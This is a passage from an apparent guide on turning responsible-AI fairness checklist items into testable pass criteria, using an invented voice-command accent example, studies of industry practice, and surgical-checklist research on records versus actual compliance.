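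The right measure depends on the harm. If the team fears that the tool overlooks good female candidates, equal opportunity is the better measure, but it relies on knowing which candidates are qualified. If candidates are labeled as qualified based on ratings from managers who undervalued women, the tool can reproduce the managers' prejudice and still get a perfect score. The ratio of selection rates does not depend on the label, but it cannot show whether a difference has a legitimate cause.

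A team cannot always avoid choosing between fairness measures by adopting all of them. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. If its high-risk predictions are equally reliable for Black and White defendants, its error rates for the two groups cannot also be equal. A criterion such as "meets all standard fairness metrics" may therefore be impossible to pass.

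### A worked example: voice commands

In this invented example, a team building a voice-command feature worries that it will work less well for people with a certain accent. The team writes down its pass criterion before testing.

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Worse service: the feature ignores or misunderstands a command |
| Groups | Speakers with accent A, common in the training data, and speakers with accent B, rare in it |
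| Measure | Difference in error rates, with one command per speaker |
| Data | New recordings, made on customers' usual devices and kept out of training |
| Largest acceptable gap | 3 percentage points |
| Sample | 1,000 speakers in group A and 200 in group B |

The feature fails 40 of the 1,000 speakers in group A (4%) and 18 of the 200 in group B (9%). The 5-point gap is over the limit. The overall failure rate would not have shown this gap. The feature fails 58 of all 1,200 speakers, so the team could have reported that it works for more than 95% of people.

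But 200 speakers is a small sample, and a few unlucky recordings could have moved the result. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges, over many repeated samples, would contain the true gap. With n for the number of speakers in a group, a simple formula is:

gap ± 1.96 × √[ e(A) × (1 − e(A)) ÷ n(A) + e(B) × (1 − e(B)) ÷ n(B) ]

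The interval here runs from about 0.9 to 9.1 points. It includes the limit of 3, so the true gap could be well below the limit or about three times the limit, and the test is inconclusive. With 2,000 speakers in group B and the same failure rates, the interval would run from about 3.3 to 6.7 points. The feature would then fail, because the whole interval is above the limit.

The next table applies the same formula to other possible results, keeping group A at 40 failures in 1,000. A result is a clear pass if the whole interval is below 3 points and a clear fail if the whole interval is above 3 points.

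| Speakers tested in group B | Clear pass | Unsettled | Clear fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Up to 8 failures (4%) | 9 to 23 failures | 24 failures or more (12%) |
| 2,000 | Up to 108 failures (5.4%) | 109 to 174 failures | 175 failures or more (8.75%) |

If an unsettled result counts as a pass, the company could release a feature that failed 23 of 200 speakers in group B, almost three times the rate in group A. The team could also improve its chances of passing by testing fewer people. If an unsettled result counts as "not yet passed", the team has a reason to recruit more speakers. This rule is safer but costs more. If the true failure rates are 4% and 9%, the team needs about 2,360 speakers in each group for an 80% chance of a clear fail.

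Some groups are too small for this kind of criterion. A company may never find 2,000 people with a rare speech impairment, so it needs a different kind for them. Recording 50 commands from each of 200 speakers would not solve the problem, because one speaker's commands tend to succeed or fail together.

A team also cannot derive the 3-point limit from statistics. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) notes that the right threshold for a fairness violation can depend heavily on context. A gap of 3 points may be tolerable when people ask for a song, but not when they call for an ambulance. If the feature fails group A 4% of the time, the limit allows a failure rate of 7% for group B, which is 75% higher. If engineers later cut group A's rate to 1%, the same limit would allow 4% for group B, which is four times as high. A team should therefore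 write down why it chose its number and whether the limit is absolute or relative.

### How teams make these choices

The invented team made its decisions in a six-row table, but real teams find them much harder. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers interviewed managers, then led seven of the teams through two 90-minute workshops on designing a disaggregated evaluation of the team's own product. Six of the seven worked on language products such as chatbots and text prediction.

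Most of the teams had no standard performance measure. Speech-to-text is an exception, because developers commonly use word error rate. A team working on text prediction normally counted how often people accepted its suggestions, but one of its members said "usage is not a success metric". A difference in usage between groups would not necessarily show that anyone was worse off.

On a fraud-detection team, the choice of measure involved competing interests. Those responsible for catching fraud wanted a strict model, but the team's customers, money-transfer companies, did not want it to flag so many of their clients. The team "gave in to the commercial point of view". The people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no part in the discussion. A pass criterion based on that measure could be precise and easy to check and still test for the wrong thing.

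Teams also identified more groups than a single evaluation could cover, and proposed ranking them by how severe the harm seemed, how easily the team could get data or fix the problem, how bad the publicity might be and how much the market mattered. One participant mentioned British English as something the team could fix quickly. Madaio and colleagues doubt that speakers of British English get especially bad service, and AI systems do not typically marginalise them. A criterion that named them would be easy to pass and not very useful. Another participant wanted the company to issue a list of groups that every team had to consider, which would at least make omissions visible.

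Data was the third obstacle. The conflict with privacy rules came up here too, and several teams considered asking their own colleagues to volunteer demographic information. One participant pointed out that this would produce data from "people who type like us, talk like us". Some teams also said that managers wanted evidence of a gap before they would pay for the evaluation that could reveal one.

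The researchers encouraged teams to continue the design work between the two workshops, which were two to six weeks apart, but none of the teams discussed it. The participants had volunteered for a study of fairness, so a less interested team would probably need a deadline and someone to enforce it. The study covered only the design of evaluations, so it cannot show whether the resulting tests would have found or reduced any harm.

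Two later interview studies suggest that few teams choose a fairness measure. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. Their recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so they probably attracted fewer people already keen on fairness than studies that advertise the subject. Only three participants used explicit fairness metrics, eleven relied on ordinary performance metrics instead, and twelve had limited or no fairness evaluation.

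One participant said of a Covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". The voice-command feature would easily pass under that rule. Another participant turned a fairness concern into the requirement that a model predict traffic levels consistently "across all road types". A team could test this, but the test would compare roads, so it would protect people only if road types happened to correspond to different communities.

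Sixteen of the 26 participants put functional features ahead of fairness. Five put fairness first or gave the two equal weight, three neglected fairness entirely, and two decided case by case. One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". The researchers explained the concept to participants who did not know it, which may have made some answers sound better informed than the participants' actual work was.

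De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 22 people from four AI projects at a South American software company, including projects on facial recognition and on translating sign language into Portuguese text. Fairness testing there was mostly ad hoc. One participant said the team had introduced people with different skin tones and "watched how the algorithm responded to each of them". This is a sensible task, but the team couldn't tell from that description what counted as a bad response.

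The metrics the projects relied on were accuracy, precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds). These can reveal a gap between groups only if a team calculates them for each group. One participant also warned that accuracy can mask a model's real performance when the data is unbalanced. Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, with little involvement from dedicated testers, although testers are used to writing conditions that software can fail. The study covers one company and the interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes, so it is better evidence of how fairness testing goes wrong than of how often it does.

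### Microsoft's release criteria

Microsoft's internal rules for product teams, the Responsible AI Standard, went further than its checklist. Version 2, published in June 2022, has three fairness goals, and the first, on quality of service, comes close to the table in the voice-command example (Microsoft, 2022).

Under this goal, a team identifies the groups at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older women. It checks whether its datasets include these groups and collects data to close any gaps. It then describes the evaluation, including its metrics and test data, and sets what Microsoft calls Responsible Release Criteria. For each metric, the team documents any minimum performance level that all groups should reach and the largest absolute or relative difference it will accept between groups. In Microsoft's Impact Assessment template, the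 team can name the groups, rank them by priority and explain how each fairness goal applies.

The second goal covers systems that directly affect access to finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. For these systems, the team sets the largest acceptable difference between the rates at which groups receive resources or opportunities. Because this target compares selection rates rather than measuring equal opportunity, the hiring tool described earlier could miss it even though it shortlists the same share of qualified men and women. The team would then have to account for the difference.

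The third goal covers outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups of people, and has no numerical target. The team writes an evaluation plan, carries it out, reconsiders the design and documents the results. Microsoft recommends working with members of the groups concerned and using red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful outputs. It acknowledges that methods for reducing these harms are less advanced than those for reducing gaps in service or allocation. A team can show that it followed its plan, but the goal does not define what result would count as a failure.

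Microsoft also left each team to choose its own numbers for the first two goals. The fairness goals do not mention sample size or uncertain results, so a team could set a limit of 3 points, test 200 people, and have no rule for interpreting an interval from 0.9 to 9.1.

A team that missed a target did not automatically fail, but it had to reconsider the system's design, document any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap, and tell customers about the gap and those factors. One of Microsoft's examples is background noise in speech recognition. If many speakers in group B work in noisy kitchens, noise might explain the whole gap, but the feature would still work badly for them, and better noise filtering might be what they need. Publishing the gap is the stronger part of this procedure because it lets customers judge the explanation for themselves.

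The voice-command example deliberately resembles Microsoft's experience with speech-to-text technology. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) explains that the Standard recorded the pattern the company had followed to improve that technology. Microsoft had learned to bring in experts early, partly to understand why performance might vary. It had also struggled with how to collect data from communities respectfully, a problem that a checklist row labelled "Data" can easily hide.

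The 2022 version is no longer current. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a "re-engineered" Standard with separate chapters for developing and deploying AI. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service or application, with further requirements for particular cases, such as AI agents. The report also describes PazaBench, a speech recognition leaderboard that initially covers 39 African languages, so Microsoft is still measuring how well speech systems work for people whom such systems have tended to serve badly. But Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a short account of the new Standard, does not mention targets for groups. The 2022 text is therefore more useful as a model for writing criteria than as a guide to what Microsoft's teams must do now.

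### Gaming the number

Practitioners who helped design the Microsoft checklist predicted that teams would game numerical criteria, and a team could game the voice-command test in several ways. It could choose short, clear commands that everyone pronounces much the same way. It could merge accent B with another accent that the feature handles well. It could even raise group A's failure rate from 4% to 7%, which would cut the gap to 2 points without helping anyone.

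A less obvious way to get a clear pass is to repeat the test. If the true gap is exactly 3 points, a single test produces a clear pass only about 2.5% of the time. A team that runs ten tests with fresh speakers has about a 22% chance of at least one clear pass, and it could report only that test.

Each of these tricks has a reasonable defence. The team can fix the groups, commands and limit before anyone sees a result. It can set a minimum level of performance for every group, as Microsoft's 2022 Standard allowed, so that it can't pass by making the feature worse for group A. Someone outside the team can keep the test recordings, and the team can report every run. The team could still choose a generous limit, so somebody else should approve it before testing starts.

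Teams may game a pass criterion, but the interview studies did not measure how often this happens. The more basic problem they point to is that only three of 26 practitioners use explicit fairness metrics, so most of the others have no fairness target to game. Even a badly chosen target gives a sceptical colleague much more to question than an instruction to "scrutinize" the product does. For errors and selection decisions, the risk of gaming justifies writing the criterion carefully but does not justify omitting it.

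### What the number leaves out

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that numerical criteria may narrow fairness to what a team can count. Madaio and colleagues argue that quantifying harms and weighing them against benefits doesn't fit the complex, messy effects that AI systems have on many people. Some of their participants wanted to multiply a harm's severity by the number of users affected. Like starting with the largest markets, this favours large groups over small ones that are already badly served.

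The voice-command test has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It counts a failed request for a song and a failed call for help as equal errors. The team could give the second more weight, but it would have to decide how much. If the team recruits only current users, it will miss people with accent B who gave up on voice commands. The error rate also won't reflect whether the assistant replies to users in a mocking imitation of their accent.

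A team can use thresholds without treating a passed test as proof of fairness. The Microsoft checklist, for example, still includes user testing for prototypes that meet every criterion. But a team under pressure may see a passing result and skip user testing and other items that have no numeric threshold. Giving those items their own pass criteria is one way to prevent this.

### Criteria for consulting affected people

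The items on seeking input from affected people are a good example. They cannot sensibly have a target such as "80% of participants approve", because people may approve of a product without knowing how it could harm them. A team can use a procedural criterion instead, which sets conditions for how it does the work. For the voice-command feature, one might read:

*Before the design review, a researcher interviews at least 12 people with accent B, including four who have stopped using voice commands. The company recruits them through community organisations and pays them. The team answers each concern in writing, with either a change or a reason for not making one, and sends the answers to the participants before release.*

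An outsider could check every part of this criterion. It is much better than "consult stakeholders", because "stakeholders" can include the company's own engineers, lawyers and managers. But a team could meet all the conditions by holding 12 conversations and refusing what people asked for in each. The number 12 is arbitrary, and the people whom community organisations can reach may differ from those they cannot.

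*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examines why companies consult people and shows how much a loose criterion would let through. Kallina, Bohné and Singh first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups, and found five expected benefits of involving stakeholders. The table lists these benefits and adds illustrative conditions for the voice-command feature.

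| Expected benefit | Condition a team could write | What the condition would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing decision power | Participants can send the design back for a second review | Whether the second review changes anything |
| Understanding the social setting | A researcher observes the feature in five homes and five workplaces | Settings that nobody visits |
| Anticipating risks | The team records and answers every new risk that participants raise | Risks that participants cannot foresee |
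| Increasing understanding and trust | Participants can explain when the device records them | Whether the company deserves their trust |
| Enabling public scrutiny | The company publishes failure rates for each group | Whether anyone can act on them |

Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them about what their companies did in practice. Commercial priorities such as customer value and compliance were the main reasons for involvement, and the researchers concluded that existing practices largely fail to deliver the benefits in the guidance. They recruited 99 of the 130 through Prolific, an online panel that could not filter for AI practitioners directly, so they relied partly on screening questions. Their conclusion nevertheless fits the earlier workshops, where teams usually involved customers and users but not other people affected by their systems.

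A company that already interviews its customers could therefore tick a checklist item about outside input without doing anything new. To prevent this, the criterion must require some participants who do not buy the product but are affected by it. For the voice-command feature, these participants might include a customer's flatmate or a visiting carer, whose speech the device also picks up.

Shifting power is the benefit a procedure is least able to guarantee. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles on software developed with outside participants, which found that in most of the projects the participants had no power to influence the core objectives. A team might ask people with accent B how to improve its recordings but never ask whether they want a device that listens all day. A stronger criterion would require the team to ask them that question before the company commits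 to the feature, and would specify which decisions their answers could still change.

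## Who owns an item and who can stop a release

The voice-command test was inconclusive because the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 9.1 points and the limit was 3. Someone now has to choose between recruiting about 1,800 more speakers and releasing the feature on schedule, but the pass criterion does not specify who.

Making one person "responsible" for the item doesn't settle it either, because the word covers four different roles.

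| Role | Who might hold it | What this person does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task | A speech researcher on the team | Recruits speakers, runs the test and reports every run |
| Owns the item | The product manager | Finds the time and money, and makes sure the test happens before the launch review |
| Approves the result | A specialist in speech and fairness from outside the team | Agrees to the groups and the limit before testing, then decides whether the result is a pass |
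| Can halt the release | The director in charge of the launch | Delays the launch until the approver accepts the result, or explains in writing why it goes ahead |

One person could both approve the result and halt the release, but they would need the expertise to interpret the result and the authority to delay a launch. Practitioners who adapted the Microsoft checklist in 2024 had trouble naming even an owner or an approver.

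### When one person holds every role

Suppose the product manager holds all four roles at a company that rewards product managers for launching on time. The manager can point out that the true gap may be as small as 0.9 points, count the result as a pass and release the feature. Or the manager can raise the limit from 3 points to 10, which makes the same result a clear pass. The manager could do either without lying or telling anyone else.

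Dividing the roles helps only if each person has the knowledge, authority and information their role requires. An approver who knows the release process but no statistics may sign because the feature failed fewer than 5% of speakers overall. A specialist without authority can write "not yet passed" and learn of the launch only afterwards. A director may have the authority to stop the release but see only a row marked "done".

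*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, cites a proposal to give conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. Releasing a product on time and judging whether it is ready are conflicting responsibilities. But *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how responsibility shared among several roles, teams or levels of management can become so diluted that no single person is answerable for a bad outcome. A company can guard against both problems by separating the roles and naming one person for each. A committee may advise the approver, but one person should sign the approval.

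### Owners by default

An unassigned item tends to fall to whoever cares most about it. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies who had all worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles. Seventeen gave interviews of about an hour, and twelve, including six of the interviewees, took part in five workshops.

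Many participants had taken on what the researchers call bridging work, helping people from different professions understand one another. Data scientists and engineers mostly judged a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers knew more about customers' concerns. An approver needs both kinds of knowledge. One product manager turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations, where everyone reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives for each use of the product. In a similar meeting about the voice-command test, the team might find that many of the failed commands were calls for help.

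Participants got little credit for this work, because most of their organisations left it out of annual appraisals. An engineer at a small consultancy wrote teaching material about fairness in her spare time, and the company later gave it to all new employees. As a woman of colour, she was often uncomfortable lecturing colleagues on why fairness mattered. Lone advocates in the Microsoft workshops had described a similar burden. Another engineer felt responsible for "holding the entire team accountable for the fairness work". People in this position have the duties of an owner but not the authority, and the arrangement may end when they change jobs.

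Colleagues also underestimated how long the work lasts. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist wondered why, since the team had already held one and got the answer. A named owner would at least have the standing to say that the team needs to reassess fairness for each new version of the product.

At a company that had repeatedly rejected a set of fairness checklists, one data scientist made fairness questions compulsory by adding them to an existing form. Every team already had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before a launch, and the data scientist made allies on the privacy team to get the questions included. People from other teams then got in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too. This is better evidence for the tactic than the predictions in the 2024 checklist study, because it describes something a company did. A compulsory form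 only ensures that somebody answers the questions, though, and a company still needs someone who can judge the answers and someone who can hold back a launch over a bad one. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted leaders to give fairness its own resources. All the participants who used privacy procedures in this way worked for companies with more than 25,000 employees, and a start-up may have no such procedure to add questions to.

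### Advice that a team may ignore

Large companies often have a specialist fairness team, which could supply the approver. Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, examined how engineers deal with such teams. In 2022 they interviewed 11 people at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The interviewees built recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, videos or posts a user sees.

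Every company had a fairness team, but it typically joined a project only after the engineers had put the model in front of real users. Most participants said they could decide whether to act on its feedback. They would normally remove a single feature from the model if the team wanted them to, but anything that took a lot of work required "another broader discussion". All 11 participants spent a tenth of their time or less on fairness. They usually began with measures from earlier projects and had devised more than five new ones by the end, often to investigate problems that appeared after release. The same engineers therefore chose the measures, applied them and largely decided which criticisms to accept.

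The legal team joined at the start, when the engineers requested data from the data team, and told the engineers which personal attributes they could not use. One engineer said, "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no'". The engineers knew the reasons for the decision and generally liked working with the lawyers. By contrast, they complained that fairness teams used unfamiliar terms, explained too little and sometimes commented on designs that were already out of date. Several of these problems arise because a fairness team that arrives after launch has missed months of discussion, and the engineers are by then busy keeping the system running.

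Fairness teams could copy the lawyers' early start and written rules. Giving a clear "no" is harder, partly because the lawyers had an easier question. They can usually determine whether a team may use a certain piece of data, whereas one engineer had thousands of user groups to consider and thought it nearly impossible to treat them all alike. Agreeing on a pass criterion in advance, such as a 3-point limit, narrows the question for the fairness team and the engineers, so the fairness team can later give a "no" that is almost as clear as a lawyer's.

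Yan and colleagues interviewed only engineers, so their study lacks the fairness teams' side. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) come close to providing it in *Minimum Viable Ethics*. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies with between 300 and 300,000 employees.

These specialists had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. One group built a fairness metric into the software its company used to compare versions of a product, but found it harder to get people to act on the metric. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist summed up the instructions for an important launch three months away: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

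Even measuring a problem could be difficult. One product team did not give the ethics staff access to the system as customers would experience it, so the staff had to write their own scripts to collect its outputs. Other teams kept release dates secret. For one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused to limit a feature it was excited to sell, but accepted stricter rules for other parts of the system.

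Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that product teams make the final decision. Several of their participants thought this was right, because someone also has to consider whether a product is useful and affordable. This is a fair argument for letting product managers weigh the consequences of a delay, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether the product passed the test, because those consequences don't affect the gap in results between two accents.

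Lawyers also had the most power here. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Lawyers can therefore be strong defenders of fairness items that the law supports, but other items may have no such defender. A product manager who worked on fairness saw "virtually no way" to get work done if it was bad for the product and skipping it posed no legal risk in the near or medium term. Participants also struggled to justify projects that helped few users. Speakers with accent B could lose out for both reasons, because poor service for a rare accent hardly affects total usage and may break no law. Protecting such a group requires an approver who can stop a release, not only argue against it.

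### What people will say in front of a manager

An approver also depends on colleagues to report what they have noticed. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what gives people a "license to critique" when their team discusses AI ethics. They recruited 16 people in four existing teams, three from companies and one from an activist group. Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game about what could go wrong with AI products. All but one participant then gave an individual interview comparing the game with discussions at work.

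One person said people could talk freely in the game because "your boss isn't here". Another said they would not have mentioned surveillance software on company laptops if managers had been in the room. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she would wonder whether she was mistaken. The only company team that played with its manager reported no such restraint, but that team's job was to evaluate the ethics of the company's products.

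People also kept quiet about concerns that seemed out of scope. One participant had heard engineers dismiss a problem as "an edge case". Engineers could easily say the same about a rare accent. Another participant thought ethical questions were not his job because a specialist committee dealt with them. Some of his teammates considered this division of labour a serious problem.

With 16 participants, the study cannot show how common any of this is. Many teams were also reluctant to take part because their work was sensitive, and they may be more guarded than the four that agreed. Still, the study gives a practical reason to separate the approver from the team's line management. The researcher running the voice-command test might notice that speakers with accent B often give up after two attempts, which the failure rate does not record. If the approver hears only the product manager's summary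 at a launch meeting, that summary could easily leave this out. Sending a written report directly to the approver would take the researcher very little extra work.

### When the model comes from another company

Many teams build on a model that another company trained, so no single organisation can fill all four roles for every part of the product. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought preventing it was someone else's job.

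An engineer who worked far from any finished product compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines. He said a customer might use the pipes as gun barrels, but "I didn't make the gun". Another engineer had assembled a machine translation demo from open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the components because others had written them, and he believed the final responsibility for bias lay with the client who deployed the system. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers stood between him and the customers.

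Each of these positions is understandable, since a toolmaker cannot inspect everything made with the tool. But if the client assumes the developers have already dealt with bias, nobody checks the translations for it. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), call this a "nobody's fault" environment. Poor records make it hard to trace a failure to its source, and each company can plausibly blame another.

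Responsibility can get lost within a company too. A user researcher told Widder and Nafus that engineers often filled in ethics assessments because it wasn't his role to do so, although he was the one who talked to customers. An engineer working on body scanners hesitated to answer questions about the wider business because he felt he lacked the authority. One team had a contractor write its first model card, a short document that describes a model's uses and limits. The contractor could write the card well but would be a poor choice to own it, since contractors leave and seldom control a budget.

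Suppose the voice-command team rents its speech recogniser. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company using someone else's AI may not know about that AI's risks, and all three could apply here. The supplier may know that the recogniser handles accent B badly and keep this confidential, or it may never have tested the accent. Or the problem may arise only when the two companies' software is used together, in which case each company could test its own part and find nothing wrong. For example, the recogniser might transcribe a regional phrase correctly, but the team's own program might not accept that phrase as a command.

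The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributes, knows, controls and can prevent, while the company using the AI remains primarily responsible. The voice-command team's director can therefore still halt the release, even though nobody on the team can retrain the recogniser. The team can test the whole feature with real speakers, add a button for people it misunderstands, or change suppliers. The owner also has to ask the supplier for error rates by accent and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. The contract should require notice of these updates, because they could make the feature worse for accent B even if the team's own code hasn't changed.

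Widder and Nafus also suggest using contracts and customers' questions to strengthen the links between companies. More modestly, they suggest that each company add what it knows to a model card passed along with the model, once someone with enough authority has decided who fills in which part. They warn that this would probably still leave out the people the product affects. Their most radical option is to stop building from general-purpose parts and work closely with the people who will use the software. They cite a team that met community health workers every week for 19 months, and less often for another six, to create a patient intake form. Few product teams could spend that much time on a voice-command feature.

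Suppliers have more influence than the pipe-maker's comparison suggests. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. Customers could still build facial recognition themselves, but with more effort. A potential client of another team wanted to track garment workers on video. An engineer who watched the footage saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and worried that the software would report their breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. The team had in effect stopped a release without the authority to do so. But the client could take its request to another supplier, and the engineer's employer had made no decision that would guide the next team.

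### Three ways to assign the work

Companies now assign fairness work more formally than they did when the first checklists appeared. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. The early studies mostly describe individual advocates who improvised. Those from 2023 onwards report more specialist jobs, steering committees, compulsory checklists and internal audits, and some employees have documentation among their performance targets. But the review also found continuing confusion over who owns the documentation, and problems with organisational support in nearly all the studies.

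The simplest arrangement is for the product manager to own the whole list and decide which items have passed. Product managers control the schedule, know the product and can get a problem fixed without asking another department. But they may choose whatever fix is quickest. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants guessed that product teams would pick a "band-aid" nine times out of ten if no responsible AI staff were involved. Before some public demonstrations, one company blocked a list of words, which broke other systems. Product teams in that study also planned in periods of two weeks to three months, and finding 1,800 speakers with a rare accent could easily take longer.

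A central review body is more independent. At the companies with the most established procedures, named individuals had to approve a product at several points before release. Teams knew the review was coming and had to think about harms beforehand. Senior leaders seemed to read the documents closely, and some flagged results that a team might have picked to look good. The reviewers required essential changes before release and allowed others to wait. At first these reviews were often optional, and ethics staff had to chase teams to take part. The reviews became compulsory once leaders supported them.

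However, reviewers who see a product only at fixed points may know little about it, and changes are expensive by the time they review it. The scientist who got three months and no say worked at a company with this kind of process. A central body can also encourage everyone else to stop thinking about fairness, like the participant who left such questions to a committee. The body also needs protection from budget cuts. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs shortly before or after taking part.

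Trained advisers in each team can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, which is what the recommender engineers wanted from their fairness teams. An adviser in the voice-command team could have pointed out in the first month that 200 speakers would be too few. But advisers are scarce, and their role often depends on the team that hosts them. One applied scientist who had worked closely with several product teams found that each gave the advisers a different amount of information, resources and priority. An adviser who reports to the product manager may also find it hard to call a result a failure, for the reasons people gave after the card game.

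None of these studies compared the three arrangements. Of the 161 studies in the 2026 review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The research therefore shows fairly well what frustrates fairness staff, but not which arrangement delays more bad releases or leaves products with smaller gaps between groups. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. Very small companies are also poorly covered, and they may have nobody outside the product team to approve anything.

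A combination of these arrangements looks most sensible, because each suits a different role. The product manager can own the item, an adviser can help the researcher design the test, and a central reviewer can approve the result. A small company could replace the reviewer with a colleague from another product or a paid outsider. This works only if the director will sometimes delay a launch when the reviewer refuses approval. To check whether that happens, a company can record every refusal, who, if anyone, overruled it, and how large the gap was after release.

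## What counts as evidence that an item was done

When a director delays or approves a launch, the company needs a record that somebody outside the team can check. Such a record can provide three grades of evidence, which support claims of very different strength: completion (the team completed the item), quality (it did the work well) and effect (the product became fairer).

For the voice-command test, a signed and dated form is evidence of completion. Evidence of quality would include the recordings, so that a second researcher could rescore them, and an account of how the team found its speakers with accent B. Evidence of effect requires at least two measurements. A gap of 1 percentage point in a single test is good news, but the gap may have been that small before the team used the checklist. The team would have to test similar speakers before and after making a change. Even then, any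 improvement might have come from a better model released by a supplier.

Most checklist records are evidence only that someone filled in the checklist, and it is easy to read more into them. The clearest evidence of how misleading that can be comes from surgery, where researchers have watched teams work and compared what the teams did with what the teams recorded.

### Ticked boxes in operating rooms

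Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, studied a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced the checklist, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that outcomes improved even though staff did not complete every item. It also describes a debate about whether the improvement came from the checklist itself or from the change in culture that came with it.

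Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked hospitals when they had adopted them and compared the three months before with the three months after, across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. According to HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, the adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

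Perhaps the checklist does little in hospitals that are already fairly safe. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was less than half the rate in the eight-city study, which left less room for improvement. Or perhaps many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The Hospitalist covered an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard, which accompanied the study, under the heading "Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely". The hospitals' adoption dates can't show which explanation is right, because the figures would be the same whether the checklist didn't work or teams didn't use it.

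Direct observation can help check whether people use a checklist as reported. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using the surgical safety checklist was standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) found, from 854 observations at ten hospitals, that compliance fell short and varied between surgical specialties.

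*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared records with behaviour in 45 gynaecological operations, all in one Copenhagen operating room that recorded video and sound. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks off on a computer. The researchers counted an item as complete only if somebody said it aloud at the right time.

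| Phase | Items | Average share completed, according to the record | Average share completed, according to the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia | 15 | 80% | 40% |
| Before the first incision | 8 | 95% | 47% |
| Before the patient leaves the room | 5 | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 28 | 89% | 47% |

The video may exaggerate the difference, since a nurse who silently read the patient's wristband would get no credit for it, though the checklist is meant to make sure everyone hears the same information. Some records were also wrong about whole phases. The researchers found no final check within the permitted time in nine of the 45 operations, yet the records reported one in 93%, or about 42. At least six records therefore describe a check the researchers did not find.

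The records also contained nothing about timing or attention. On the video, an average of about three quarters of the people present stopped what they were doing for the checks. The eight checks before the incision typically took about 40 seconds.

The study covered only one operating room, so it cannot establish how inaccurate such records are elsewhere, and the staff may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the cameras. It is still a warning for AI teams, because the records were inaccurate even though most surgical items are concrete, such as confirming the patient's identity, and the people ticking them were in the room. An item like "scrutinize the vision" is much vaguer, and a manager may tick it weeks after the meeting. A company that wants evidence of quality could occasionally have someone from outside the team sit in on these discussions and compare them with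 the records.

### A record for the voice-command test

For a test, a good record can replace much of this observation because an outsider can use it to repeat the test. The next table shows what the record might contain after the inconclusive result.

| Entry | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Gap of no more than 3 points; approved before testing began | Whether anyone moved the limit after seeing the result |
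| Data version | Recording set 2, with collection dates and recruitment method | Whether the speakers resemble the people the feature serves |
| Code version | Exact build of the feature and version of the supplier's model | Whether customers received the software that the team tested |
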